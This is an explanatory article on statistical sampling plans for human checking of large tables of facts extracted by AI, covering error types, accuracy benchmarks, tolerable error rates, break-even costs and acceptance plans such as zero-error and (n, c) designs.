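# Sampling Designs for Human Verification of Large Volumes of AI-Extracted Facts

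## What is being checked, and why only part of it

Human verification of AI-extracted facts means comparing data that an AI system has copied out of documents with the documents themselves. Law firms, hospitals and research groups have long paid staff to read contracts, patient charts or scientific articles and type the important details into a table. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do much of this reading, so quickly that nobody has time to check the whole table. Reviewers therefore usually check a sample of the entries and use it to judge the accuracy of the rest.

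### From documents to a table

An extraction pipeline starts with a schema, the list of fields the user wants filled in. Each field has a name, a type (such as a date, a number, or a yes or no) and a short description of what belongs in it. The software converts one document at a time into text or page images and passes it to the model with the schema. The model returns one record per document, and the software combines the records into a table. *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026) defines the task as a function that takes a document and a schema and returns structured data with evidence. If the document doesn't contain the information for a field, the model should leave that field empty. The evidence is a page number and, in some systems, a box around the exact words. General-purpose models return no evidence unless the user asks for it.

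Suppose a company has 5,000 contracts and a schema of 20 fields, such as governing law, expiry date and termination notice period. That makes 100,000 cells. The AI system returns a value in 70,000 of them, each with a citation (the passage, page or link shown as the source), and leaves the other 30,000 blank. An extracted fact is one value that the system reports for one field of one document, so this example has 70,000 of them.

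A reviewer needs about two minutes to open the cited page, find the passage and compare it with the value. Checking all 70,000 values would take about 2,300 hours, which is more than a year of full-time work for one person. Extraction costs very little by comparison. Lincoln, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) calculated in *A Few Good Clauses* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 filled in 26 fields from a long contract for about 26 cents. At that price, extracting the values from all 5,000 contracts would cost the company about $1,300.

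### How an entry can fail

The table below shows six of the 20 entries for one of the invented contracts. A reviewer sees the first three columns and has to open the contract to learn what is in the fourth.

| Field | Value returned | Citation | In the contract itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governing law | England and Wales | Clause 22.1, page 18 | England and Wales, clause 22.1 |
| Termination notice | 30 days | Clause 14.2, page 11 | 90 days; the 30 days in clause 14.2 apply only to unpaid invoices |
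| Annual contract value | $1.2 million | Clause 6.1, page 5 | No annual figure anywhere |
| Expiry date | 31 March 2028 | Page 1 | 31 March 2028, but in clause 3.1 on page 4 |
| Renewal notice | (blank) | (none) | 60 days, in a schedule on page 31 |
| Liability cap | (blank) | (none) | No cap |

The governing law and the blank for the liability cap are correct. The termination notice is a wrong value, because the contract contradicts it. The model found a real number in the right part of the document but gave it as the answer to the wrong question. In *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues (2025) classified mistakes like this one in 180 extractions by Elicit, an AI research assistant, and by ChatGPT. Seven of the 180 contained incorrect data. Some of these values appeared nowhere in the article, some were real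 numbers under the wrong label, and one came from the right type of calculation on the wrong inputs.

The annual contract value is unsupported. The contract does not state one, but the system filled in the cell anyway. Zhang and colleagues describe this as the characteristic failure on dense forms, where many fields are legitimately empty. From here on, an unsupported value counts as wrong, since nobody can rely on it.

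The expiry date is right, but its citation is wrong. This does not harm the person who uses the data, so it should not count towards the error rate, but it slows down the person who checks it. Wrong citations are common. In the *ExtractBench* tests, the best system scored 84.9% for returning a correct value with the correct page, but only 46.4% for returning a correct value with a box on the correct words. A reviewer who opens page 1 and finds no expiry date cannot tell at first whether the value was invented or appears elsewhere in the contract. Finding out means searching the other pages, which takes longer than two minutes.

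The renewal notice is a missed fact because the information is in the contract but the system did not extract it. A wrong value, an unsupported value and a wrong citation all sit in a filled cell, so a reviewer can find the problem by starting from that cell. The blank for the renewal notice looks the same as the correct blank for the liability cap, so a reviewer could check all 70,000 values correctly and still not find any missed facts.

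Some missed facts leave no blank. If a contract has four parties and the system lists three, the cell looks complete. Zhang and colleagues found that on documents of more than 50 pages, systems lost accuracy mostly by dropping whole records, and much less by misreading them. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 87.9% on documents of up to ten pages and 27.9% on the long ones. Omission is also common in shorter material. Cox, Osorio Mosquera and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Systematic Literature Reviews in Metabolic Phenotyping*, classified 164 mistakes by OpenAI models, and 83 involved leaving out information that was in the source. That count includes mistakes in choosing articles and rating their quality as well as in extracting data. Finding missed facts requires separate methods that start from the documents.

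### How accurate extraction is now

Published tests often report precision and recall. Precision is C/M and recall is C/G, where C is the number of correct values, M is the number of values the system returned, and G is the number of values in a reference table made by people. A missed fact lowers only recall, while a wrong value usually lowers both, because it adds to M and leaves a reference value unmatched. The F1 score combines precision and recall as 2C/(M + G). Precision matters most to someone checking the 70,000 values, because one minus precision is the share of returned values that are wrong.

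Lincoln and colleagues at Onit, a legal software company, ran the test closest to the running example. They had lawyers label 24 public contracts for 26 fields and gave the same contracts to several models. Claude Opus 4.6 had 78% precision and 86% recall, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had 69% and 90%. Onit's own model did best overall, with 81% and 87%. At 78% precision, the running example would contain more than 15,000 wrong values.

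That average probably understates the models' accuracy. The scoring rules required an exact string match for several fields and did not convert dates or currencies into a common format, so some answers counted as errors differed only in wording or format. The average also hides large differences between fields. Every model had an F1 score above 0.92 on governing law, and none scored above 0.48 on annual contract value.

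Data extraction from scientific articles shows the same unevenness. Wang-Silvanto, Jajoo and colleagues used the AI functions of one commercial platform to repeat a finished human review of the costs of pancreatic cancer (*Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, 2026). The drug company Astellas sponsored this health-economics case study. A reviewer compared each item with the human table. Mean accuracy was 72.9%, ranging from 57.7% to 88.5% across articles. On average, 13.4% of items were incorrect, 5.3% incomplete and 7.9% missing. Results were worst for cost figures, 25.4% of which were incorrect.

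Cox and colleagues got a much better result, 92.0% across 23 parameters in 33 articles on Long COVID, with an older model, OpenAI's o3-mini. But the model was right only 57.6% of the time about how long after infection patients had joined a study, which articles report in different ways.

Some of the spread comes from what each team counts as an error. *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers* (Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues, 2025) compared Elicit's entries for seven variables in 20 clinical trials with those of trained nursing and health researchers. Of Elicit's entries, 4.3% deviated from the human version and another 45.7% were "partially equal", meaning that something important was missing. The error rate is therefore 4% or 50%, depending on whether an incomplete answer counts as wrong. Anyone planning a check has to decide this for each field before review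 starts.

Elicit has changed since those 2024 extractions, and models have improved a great deal. Simsa, Buts and colleagues (2026), in *Automating data extraction in meta-research*, tested newer models on 18 variables from 43 psychology papers. Claude 4.6 Opus was right 91.3% of the time and GPT-5.2 88.7%, with a list counted as wrong if any element was missing. Across the five models tested, accuracy ranged from 100% for a paper's title to 72.6% for the software packages its authors used.

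Fields that require judgement or combining several details remain much harder to extract. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Automated Evidence Synthesis in Neuroimaging AI*, four models of the same generation exactly matched the experts on about 90% of simple categorical fields but on fewer than 16% of the most complex ones. *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction* (Tan, D'Souza and Auer, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 and four open-weight models without search or other tools. The average F1 was about 65% for single fields and about 43% when the models had to link several fields correctly, such as a study population with its own sample size and location. Contracts pose the same difficulty when they set different prices for different products and years.

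The newest figures, from November 2026, are in *ExtractBench Pro* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), also from the extraction company LlamaIndex, which used 100 artificial documents designed to be difficult. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working as a coding agent that could write and run programs, scored 96.3% when only the values had to be right and 72.2% when the source location also had to be right. No system got more than 61 of the 100 documents entirely correct.

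These scores also count correctly blank cells as correct, so they do not directly give the error rate for filled cells. In the running example, a score of 96% over all 100,000 cells would leave about 4,000 wrong. If all of those were filled, 5.7% of the 70,000 filled cells would be wrong.

None of these numbers can be used as the error rate of a particular table, because documents, fields, models and scoring rules differ too much and several of the testers sell extraction software.

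### The human reference is not clean either

All of these scores measure agreement with tables that people made, and people often make errors when extracting data. *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* (Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper, 2017) reviews the research on this. In one of the experiments it describes, people made errors in about a quarter of the items, including omissions in 10 to 12%, and experienced extractors did no better than beginners. In *OphthoACR (Ophthalmology Automated Chart Review)*, manual review of eye-surgery charts was 82.3% accurate and took 25 minutes per chart. Fatigue and haste explain some of these errors. The discussion in *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease* also points to the burden of searching, since a reviewer with many notes may stop at the first plausible value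 or miss a mention.

Two people working independently do better, but they still leave errors. *Core open science practices in major medical journals* used two trained evaluators and an expert to settle disagreements, yet an audit still led to corrections in about a third of the labels for data sharing, mostly because of disagreement over definitions. Simsa and colleagues rechecked 65 reference entries that most of their models had seemed to get wrong, and changed 30.8% of them. They did not recheck entries where most models agreed with the reference, so mistakes shared by the models and the reference may remain. Some of the AI errors counted in these tests are therefore human errors, and some AI answers were probably marked correct because they matched a human mistake.

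### Batches, samples and confidence

Factory inspectors and financial auditors developed methods for partial checks long before AI. An inspector who has to destroy a fuse to test it cannot test every fuse, and an auditor cannot trace every invoice of a large company. Both check a sample and draw a conclusion about the whole.

The batch, called a lot in industrial texts, is the whole set of extracted facts on which someone makes a single accept-or-reject decision. The company could treat its 70,000 values as one batch or each of the 20 fields as a separate batch. The batch's error rate is the share of its facts that are wrong. The check is meant to estimate this rate, which nobody knows in advance.

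In a random sample, chance alone decides which facts a reviewer sees. In the simplest form, every fact in the batch is equally likely to be selected. Checking only the first 200 rows of the table would be unreliable because they might all come from about 15 contracts, and errors tend to cluster. In one document of *ExtractBench Pro*, overlooking a single instruction about amended filings could make 308 of 3,986 fields wrong. Whether a reviewer happened to draw that document could determine whether they thought the system was terrible or nearly perfect.

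Suppose that 3,500 of the 70,000 values are wrong, an error rate of 5%. A random sample of 200 takes a reviewer less than seven hours and should contain about 10 wrong values, but the number varies from sample to sample. About 97 in 100 such samples would contain between 4 and 16 wrong values, an apparent error rate of between 2% and 8%. Sampling risk is the chance that a sample differs enough from its batch to make a bad batch look acceptable or a good one look bad. A larger sample reduces this risk, and the size needed can be calculated.

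The confidence level quantifies this risk. A statement such as "fewer than 9% of the values are wrong, with 95% confidence" means that the method used would produce a true statement for at least 95 of every 100 samples drawn the same way. People often misread it to mean that 95% of the values are right.

Confidence levels account only for sampling risk, the chance that the sample does not represent the whole table. They are valid only if reviewers recognise every wrong value in the sample, and reviewers miss some. A tired reviewer may glance at clause 14.2, see "30 days" and approve the entry. Checking more items does not fix this. If reviewers went through all 70,000 values and overlooked one wrong value in five, sampling risk would be zero, but 700 of the 3,500 wrong values would still be in the table.

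## Setting the tolerable error rate

The sample size needed depends on the error rate the company can tolerate. Suppose a reviewer checks 60 random values from the contracts table and finds none wrong. If the company can accept 5% of the values being wrong, this is good evidence that the table is accurate enough, because a table with 5% wrong values would produce 60 correct ones in a row less than 5% of the time. If the company can accept only 1%, the same result is weak evidence, because a table with 1% wrong values would produce it more than half the time.

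Before the check begins, someone has to decide which errors count, what share of wrong values is acceptable (the tolerable error rate), and how much risk of accepting a bad batch the company will take. These choices depend on how the company will use the data, so statistical methods can't determine them.

### Which errors count

*Measuring Data Quality* (2023), a chapter of a practice guide for clinical trial data managers, uses the US Institute of Medicine's definition of quality data as data that support the same conclusions as error-free data. By that standard, an error counts if correcting it would change what somebody concludes or does. In the contracts table, a termination notice of 30 days instead of 90 counts as an error, but "England & Wales" instead of "England and Wales" does not.

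The same chapter warns that the error rate depends on which fields are counted. In its example, two vendors inspect the same database and find the same ten errors. One divides by 100,000 fields. The other leaves out the default fields, which nobody had to enter, and divides by 50,000, so its error rate is twice as high. In the contracts table, 3,500 wrong values are 5% of the 70,000 filled cells but 3.5% of all 100,000 cells, so the table meets a 4% limit only if blank cells are counted. The company should count only the filled cells, because blank cells need a different kind of check.

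### Accepting a bad batch and rejecting a good one

Because of sampling risk, the company may accept a table with too many wrong values, or reject a good one and spend weeks checking it unnecessarily. *AS 2315*, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) standard on sampling in audits of US public companies, calls these the risk of incorrect acceptance and the risk of incorrect rejection. Nobody has a reason to recheck a table that was wrongly accepted, but a wrong rejection leads to extra work that would ordinarily bring the auditor to the right conclusion, so the PCAOB regards it as a loss of efficiency.

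Factory inspectors control both risks by choosing two quality levels. *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?*, a page in the statistics handbook of the US standards institute NIST, defines them. The acceptable quality level (AQL) is an error rate low enough that a batch should nearly always pass. The lot tolerance percent defective (LTPD) is a rate so high that a batch should nearly always fail. The producer's risk is the chance of rejecting a batch whose error rate equals the AQL, and the consumer's risk is the chance of accepting one whose error rate equals the LTPD. Each risk is typically set between 1% and 20%. From these four numbers, an inspector can work out an acceptance plan, which is how many items to check and how many errors to allow. If the company chose an AQL of 2% and an LTPD of 5%, a table with 3% wrong values could pass or fail, and the company would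 have to be content with either result.

Batches with a defect rate equal to the acceptable quality level (AQL) mostly pass inspection, and so do many that are slightly worse, so the AQL is not an upper limit, though its name can suggest one. For example, the FDA's *Surgeons' Gloves and Patient Examination Gloves; Defects* (2011) gives an AQL of 1.5% for surgeons' gloves and 2.5% for examination gloves in the same leak test. The tolerable error rate is closer to the LTPD, since it is the highest share of wrong values the user will accept. If the company wants protection against a 5% error rate and uses a standard plan with an AQL of 5%, it will accept most of the tables it meant to reject.

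### Rates in other fields

Auditors test controls, which are internal procedures such as requiring a manager to approve each payment. A deviation is a case where staff did not follow the procedure. Under AS 2315, an auditor who relies heavily on the sample might tolerate deviations in 5% of cases or fewer. An auditor who also has other evidence, such as interviews or direct observation, or plans to rely less on the control might tolerate 10% or more. The sample must be larger when the tolerable rate is lower, when the deviation rate the auditor expects is closer to the tolerable rate, or when the auditor will accept less risk of trusting a control that does not work.

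These percentages don't transfer directly to extracted facts. A payment without a signature may still be correct, and the PCAOB notes that deviations ordinarily produce errors in the accounts at a lower rate. A wrong value in the contracts table is already an error, so a 5% limit is more lenient there than in an audit of signatures.

The standard's appendix gives a formula for the allowed risk of incorrect acceptance in the sample, TD = AR/(IR × CR × AP). AR is the overall risk that the auditor is willing to accept. IR is the risk that a serious error arises, CR the risk that the company's own controls miss it, and AP the risk that the auditor's other tests miss it. With AR at 5% and no other safeguard (so IR, CR and AP are all 100%), TD is 5%. If the controls would stop a serious error half the time, TD rises to 10%. The formula leaves out reviewers' own mistakes, so the real risk is higher.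 A company whose only safeguard is the sample should also not use the higher risk levels of auditors who combine several kinds of evidence.

Clinical data managers are much stricter than auditors. *Measuring Data Quality* gives popular limits of 50 errors per 10,000 fields overall (0.5%), 0 to 10 for critical variables and 20 to 100 for the rest. CIBMTR's *Passing Criteria* allows up to 3% in critical fields, at least 30 times the limit for critical variables above. CIBMTR, the Center for International Blood and Marrow Transplant Research, collects data from transplant hospitals. The limits probably differ because those in *Measuring Data Quality* apply to copying data from a study form into a database, which is easier than finding it in a patient's chart. Even so, a company cannot look up the right rate for its contracts.

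### The break-even error rate

It can, however, work out a rate from its own figures by finding when checking saves more time than it takes. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) treats checking as a search. An AI draft contains an error with probability q. If there is one, the reviewer needs k minutes on average to find it, and is equally likely to find it in any minute of looking. Repairing an error takes R minutes. An error that slips through takes up c minutes later, usually of someone else's time.

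In the first minute, the reviewer finds an error with a probability of about q/k. Each find saves c − R minutes, the later cost minus the repair. The first minute therefore saves q(c − R)/k minutes on average, and it is worth spending only if that is more than one minute. This gives the break-even rate:

q > k/(c − R)

Each later minute of checking is less useful, because the longer a reviewer searches without finding an error, the less likely it is that there is one. If the first minute isn't worthwhile, no later minute is. In Lijo's example, k = 5, c = 600 and R = 10, so the break-even rate is 5/590, or about 0.85%. The reviewer should check an AI system's drafts if its error rate is higher than that, and otherwise use them unchecked.

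Above the break-even rate, the model's best checking time is k × ln(q(c − R)/k), or about nine minutes if 5% of drafts contain an error. A reviewer who follows this rule lets errors through in 0.85% of drafts, whether 5% or 30% of them originally contained errors. So a more accurate AI system shortens the checking, but the finished work does not become more accurate until the system's own error rate falls below 0.85%.

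Satō (1977), in *Separated Effects of a Cost Function and a Prior Distribution*, used the same expression for factory inspection, with a fixed cost of testing one item in place of k. Baudin (2017) describes a simpler version, without the repair cost, by the quality-control expert W. Edwards Deming. Deming concluded that a factory should inspect everything above the break-even rate and nothing below it, and that acceptance sampling was a waste of money. This serious objection to sampling applies fully only when the factory already knows its error rate. The contracts company does not know its rate, so it needs a sample to find out which side of the break-even rate its table is on. This makes the break-even rate a natural choice for the tolerable error rate.

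Satō's version fits the contracts better than Lijo's, because a reviewer compares one value with one cited passage and then stops. If the check takes two minutes, a wrong value causes a loss equal to 600 minutes of work, and a correction takes 10 minutes, the break-even rate is 2/590, or 0.34%. The reliability of this figure depends mostly on c. Lijo did not measure downstream costs, and Satō noted that lost goodwill is hard to estimate. The break-even rate rises to 1.8% if the loss from a wrong value is two hours instead of ten, and falls to 0.08% if it is a 40-hour week. The formula also uses an average, and a single wrong liability cap could cost more than all the other errors together. A company that could not absorb that loss should set its limit below the break-even rate.

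Lijo assumes that a search has no natural end, and when he simulated reviewers whose chance of finding an error changed as they went on, the rule for how long to check no longer held. This matters little for a two-minute comparison, but the model also leaves out false alarms, which matter more. If a reviewer turned one correct value in 100 into a wrong one, each check of a correct value would add six minutes on average, and the break-even rate for the contracts would rise from 0.34% to about 1.3%. The assumption of at most one error per draft has the opposite effect. Someone who notices that the system has confused the notice period for unpaid invoices with the general one can look for the same mistake in hundreds of other contracts, so finding it is worth more than c − R.

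The model also suggests that guarding against underestimates of the AI system's error rate matters more than guarding against overestimates. With k at 5 minutes, a reviewer who believes the system makes a tenth of the errors it does loses about 34 minutes per draft, including time lost later to missed errors. A reviewer who believes it makes ten times as many as it does loses about 7 minutes.

### What the data is for

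The harm a wrong value does depends on how people use it. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK's audit regulator, makes the same point about checking AI output. Its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (March 2026) describes, as illustrations rather than rules, how a hypothetical audit firm might use two tools.

One tool summarises a client's board minutes to help auditors see where the accounts are most likely to be wrong. The firm requires the auditor to read the minutes and confirm that the summary is complete and accurate. The other tool extracts terms such as bonuses and refunds from the client's sales contracts and gives each contract a risk score. Auditors then test the high-scoring contracts in detail. They must consider whether the overall result fits what they know about the client, but they do not have to review each classification.

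The contracts get the lighter review, even though they bear directly on reported revenue, because the scores only decide which contracts a person will examine. If the tool flags a harmless contract, the auditor loses some time. If it tends to miss risky ones, the firm can lower the threshold so that the tool selects more, and it may have other tests of the same revenue. The summary directly shapes the auditor's understanding of the client, so if it leaves out a lawsuit that the board discussed, the auditor might not plan any work on it. The firm considered using a more complex tool with a lighter review, but doubted that current models were consistent enough. Because someone was also reading the minutes, it tolerated more errors from the summary tool than it otherwise would have.

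A weakness of the contract example is that a risky contract with a low score gets no individual review by default, so the firm depends on tests it ran before releasing the tool. The FRC considers those tests a good proxy for performance in use, but this holds only if the client's contracts resemble the ones in the tests. Daniel Clark, chair of the Technology Faculty Board at the accountancy body ICAEW, warned in its *How helpful is FRC’s guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026) that auditors cannot assume such a tool has finished checking the contracts for them.

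The same column of a table can therefore need different error limits for different uses. If the company's lawyers use the expiry dates to list contracts to read, they will catch most dates that are too early, and only a date that is too late will keep a contract off the list. If software sends renewal notices straight from the table, every wrong date does harm.

### Critical and minor fields

A single rate for all 20 fields ignores these differences and lets accurate fields hide inaccurate ones. In the tests by Lincoln and colleagues, Onit's model did best overall but trailed the best result by more than 0.05 F1 on seven of the 26 fields. These included the end date, renewal term and annual contract value, on which deadlines and payments depend.

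The type of data does not reliably predict where errors will occur. *Who Fails Where?* (2026), a study of ultrasound reports on endometriosis, found that a model was right on 97.3% of dates and 92.7% of numbers, but on only 77.3% of categories and 80.0% of text fields. It concludes that uniform human oversight is neither necessary nor efficient, and recommends mandatory checks for fields where the model is weak. That is sensible advice on how to allocate reviewers' time, but the tolerable error rate should depend on the harm a wrong value would do, even in fields the model usually gets right.

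The company might divide its fields as follows. All the costs are invented, and the break-even rates assume a two-minute check.

| | 5 critical fields | 15 minor fields |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Liability cap, termination notice, expiry date | Contract title, place of signing |
| Filled values | 15,000 | 55,000 |
| Cost of an undetected wrong value | 600 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Cost of a correction | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
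| Break-even rate | 0.34% | 5% |
| Tolerable error rate | 0.3% | 5% |
| Rate that should nearly always pass | 0.1% | 2% |
| Allowed risk of accepting a batch at the tolerable rate | 5% | 10% |

Together, the two limits allow 2,795 wrong values, about 4% of the table. A single 4% limit would allow almost the same number, but all of them could be in the critical fields, where they would make up nearly 19% of the values.

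Two groups are still a compromise, because one bad minor field can go unnoticed among 14 good ones. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan* describes military purchasing plans in which the producer and the consumer are expected to agree on an AQL for each product characteristic. For the company, that would mean 20 limits and 20 samples. However the fields are grouped, the people who run the extraction and the people who will use the table should agree on the limits before anyone checks the sample, because it is tempting to decide that 6% is acceptable after finding 5.5%.

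The error rate in the critical fields will probably far exceed its limit, given the accuracy of current systems on contracts. The company may as well plan to check all 15,000 of those values, which would take about 500 hours, and sample the other 55,000.

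## How many facts to check

The company plans to check every value in its five critical fields and to sample the 55,000 values in the 15 minor ones. The sample size depends on the tolerable error rate, the risk of accepting a bad batch, and whether the company will still accept the batch after finding a few errors. The calculations below assume that reviewers catch every error and that errors occur independently. In practice, reviewers miss some errors and errors cluster in certain documents, so the required samples are larger.

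### Samples with no wrong values

The simplest plan is to check n random facts and accept the batch only if all of them are right. If a share p of the batch is wrong, one random fact is right with probability 1 − p, and n random facts are all right with probability (1 − p)^n. To keep the risk of accepting a batch at the tolerable rate down to 5%, the company sets p to that rate and solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p),

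and rounds n up to a whole number. At two minutes a check, this gives the following.

| To support "fewer than … of the values are wrong" with 95% confidence | Checks, all of them right | Reviewer's time |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 2 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 10 hours |
| 0.3% | 998 | 33 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 100 hours |

By the rule of three, if n checks find no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n. The rule comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for the error rate p. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so n × p is about 3. A reviewer who checks 150 facts and finds no errors can therefore be 95% confident that less than about 2% of the batch is wrong. A limit ten times lower requires about ten times as many checks.

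People tend to infer more from a clean sample than it supports. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the formula to safety tests in which researchers try to provoke harmful answers from a chatbot. A model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 has a 73% chance of giving none on a widely used set of 313 prompts. A clean result on 520 prompts supports only the claim that the rate of harmful answers is below 0.57%.

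The same arithmetic applies to much smaller samples. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) considers when to let an AI agent act without a person approving each action. It rejects the rule "after ten clean approvals" because nobody had derived the number. Ten clean results are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. An operator who can tolerate a failure rate of 10% needs 29 clean results.

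A better statistical test can't reduce these numbers by much. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), which deals with object detection for vehicles, shows that the sample size required when no errors are found is the minimum for any test that makes no assumptions about how errors are distributed and never treats a sample with fewer errors as weaker evidence. Any error in the sample raises the required size.

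### When the sample contains errors

The formula needs one more step if the reviewer finds k wrong values among n. The exact upper limit, named after the statisticians Clopper and Pearson, is the error rate p at which a sample of n would contain k or fewer wrong values only 5% of the time:

Σ (from i = 0 to k) of [n! / (i!(n − i)!)] × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i) = 0.05

When k = 0, the equation reduces to (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For larger k, the spreadsheet function BETA.INV(0.95, k + 1, n − k) gives p. If a reviewer checks 200 of the contract values and finds 10 wrong, the best estimate of the error rate is 5% and the upper limit is 8.3%, so the company cannot claim an error rate below 5%, or even below 8%.

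The next table shows how many checks each claim needs, at 95% confidence, when the sample contains a given number of wrong values.

| Wrong values in the sample | Checks for "below 5%" | Checks for "below 1%" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |
| 3 | 153 | 773 |

Fewer checks are enough at lower confidence. For the 5% limit at 90% confidence, *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for certifying the reliability of trained AI agents, gives 45 checks with no failures or 77 with one. Each number in the table assumes a plan fixed in advance. Moving down a column while checking raises the risk of error, as the part on stopping early explains.

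### Why the size of the batch hardly matters

None of these formulas includes the number of facts in the batch, because if 5% of the batch is wrong, a random fact has a 5% chance of being wrong whether the batch contains 1,000 facts or a million. Batch size matters only when the sample is a large part of the batch, because each correct fact the reviewer removes then noticeably raises the error rate among the rest. The textbook *Statistical Quality Control* compares lots that are 5% defective, using samples of 20 with no defects allowed. A lot of 1,000 passes with a probability of 0.355, and an infinitely large lot with a probability of 0.358.

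Many factories used to inspect a fixed percentage of each lot, mistakenly believing that this gave the same protection whatever the lot size. The same textbook shows that when lots are 4% defective, a 10% sample with no defects allowed passes 81% of lots of 50, 65% of lots of 100, 42% of lots of 200 and fewer than 2% of lots of 1,000. A supplier could therefore get more poor goods accepted by sending them in small lots.

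The rule "check 5% of the facts" has the same fault. The table shows what happens to batches with 5% of their values wrong if the company accepts a batch only when its sample contains no errors.

| Facts in the batch | Checks under the 5% rule | Chance that the batch passes | Checks that limit this chance to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 59% | 51 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 7% | 57 |
| 70,000 | 3,500 | practically zero | 59 |

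The rule checks far too few facts in small batches and far too many in large ones. For the full contracts table, it would cost 117 hours to establish something that two hours can establish. (For the two smaller batches, the calculation uses the hypergeometric distribution, which allows for the facts already removed. The simpler formula is accurate enough when the batch is at least ten times the size of the sample.)

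The number of checks does depend on the number of batches. If the company wants a separate decision on each of its 20 fields, each field needs its own sample, and 20 samples of 59 come to 1,180 checks. A single sample of 59 from the whole table would include only about three values from each field, too few to judge any one field.

### Acceptance plans that allow a few errors

A plan that accepts a batch only when every checked fact is right protects well against bad batches but rejects many good ones. An acceptance plan (n, c) means checking n random facts and accepting the batch if at most c of them are wrong. The 299 clean checks above are the plan (299, 0). The plan (773, 3) gives the same protection against a batch with 1% wrong values, but the two plans differ in how often they accept better batches. An operating characteristic (OC) curve shows this difference by giving the probability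 that a plan accepts a batch at each possible error rate. The values for the two plans are as follows.

| Share of the batch that is wrong | Accepted by (299, 0) | Accepted by (773, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | 99% |
| 0.2% | 55% | 93% |
| 0.3% | 41% | 80% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 46% |
| 1% | 5% | 5% |
| 2% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |

A batch with one wrong value in 1,000 has a tenth of the error rate the limit allows, yet (299, 0) rejects it 26% of the time. The larger plan takes 16 more hours of checking but rejects it less than 1% of the time. If people check all 70,000 values after a rejection, which takes about 2,300 hours, the extra 16 hours are well worth spending.

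The acceptance number c should be well below the tolerable error rate multiplied by n. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* works through the plan (52, 3), which accepts a batch if a sample of 52 contains at most three errors (5.8%). This plan is too lenient for a company with a 5% limit, because it accepts a batch with 5% wrong values 74% of the time and one with 10% wrong values 22% of the time.

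The company designs a plan by choosing two points on the curve. For the minor fields, a batch with 2% wrong values should fail at most 5% of the time, and a batch with 5% should pass at most 10% of the time (a risk written β). These conditions give two equations for n and c, which have no direct solution, so a program searches for one. It starts with c = 0 and finds the smallest n that makes a 5% batch pass no more than 10% of the time, which is 45. But a 2% batch would pass (45, 0) only 40% of the time, not the required 95%, so the program raises c by one and tries again. The first plan that satisfies both conditions is (306, 10). It accepts 95.4% of batches at 2% and 9.9% of batches at 5%, and checking the 306 values takes about ten hours.

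For the critical fields, where the limit is 0.3% and an error rate of 0.1% should pass, the same search gives a plan of roughly 4,000 checks, more than a quarter of the 15,000 values. If the sample failed, people would still have to check the rest, so the company has little reason to sample these fields instead of checking every value.

### When to insist on zero errors

SQC Online's *About Accept-On-Zero (AOZ) Plans* attributes part of the popularity of zero-error plans to companies, such as car and drug makers, that fear lawsuits and want no evidence that they knowingly passed a batch with defects in it. A plan that allows errors protects consumers equally well if it meets the same limit, and a batch can contain defects even when the sample has none.

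The main advantage of a zero-error plan is its small sample, which is useful when the batch is probably either almost perfect or very bad. *When and How to Use Zero Acceptance Number Sampling* (Levinson, 2018) recommends it to suppliers who are extremely confident in their quality. Minitab's *How do I create an accept on none (C=0) acceptance sampling plan?* warns that if quality is not close to perfect, the inspector will reject more lots and will probably inspect more items in total. When a batch is very bad, the plan shows this quickly. If 5% of the contract values are wrong, the reviewer will find the first error after about 20 checks on average, or 40 minutes, and can stop there. A first run will probably end this way, given how accurate AI systems currently are on contracts.

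The choice of plan also depends on what happens after a rejection. If the company can correct its instructions to the model and rerun the extraction for a few hundred dollars, it can afford to reject some good batches. If rejection means months of manual checking, it should use a plan that allows some errors in the sample.

### Where these plans come from

Harold Dodge and Harry Romig popularised acceptance sampling, and according to NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?* the US military first applied it to bullets in the Second World War. The military turned the method into tables where a purchasing clerk could look up a sample size and an acceptance number without a statistician. *Military Standard 105* (Cook, 2022) traces these tables from work at Bell Labs in the 1930s, through a wartime standard and five revisions, to the civilian standards, including ISO 2859-1, that replaced it after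 1995. The tables also set rules for changing the sampling plan. In the military version, an inspector who has rejected two of five consecutive lots has to use a stricter plan until five lots in a row pass.

ISO published the third edition of its international standard, *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes*, in January 2026. According to ISO, the methods suit records and administrative procedures as well as manufactured goods, so checking extracted facts is not an unusual use. But the standard is meant for a continuing series of lots from one producer and one process, and much of the buyer's protection comes from switching to stricter plans after bad results. A company that extracts one table from its old contracts has only one lot, so it doesn't get that protection.

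The standard fits well if the company processes 500 new contracts a month with the same model, instructions and schema. A new model would be a new production process, so its lots should form a separate series. The new edition also replaces the printed OC curve for each plan with an explanation of how to construct one. Anyone who uses a plan from its tables for a single batch should construct the curve, since it shows how often the plan would accept a batch at the tolerable rate.

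### Estimating the rate and deciding on the batch

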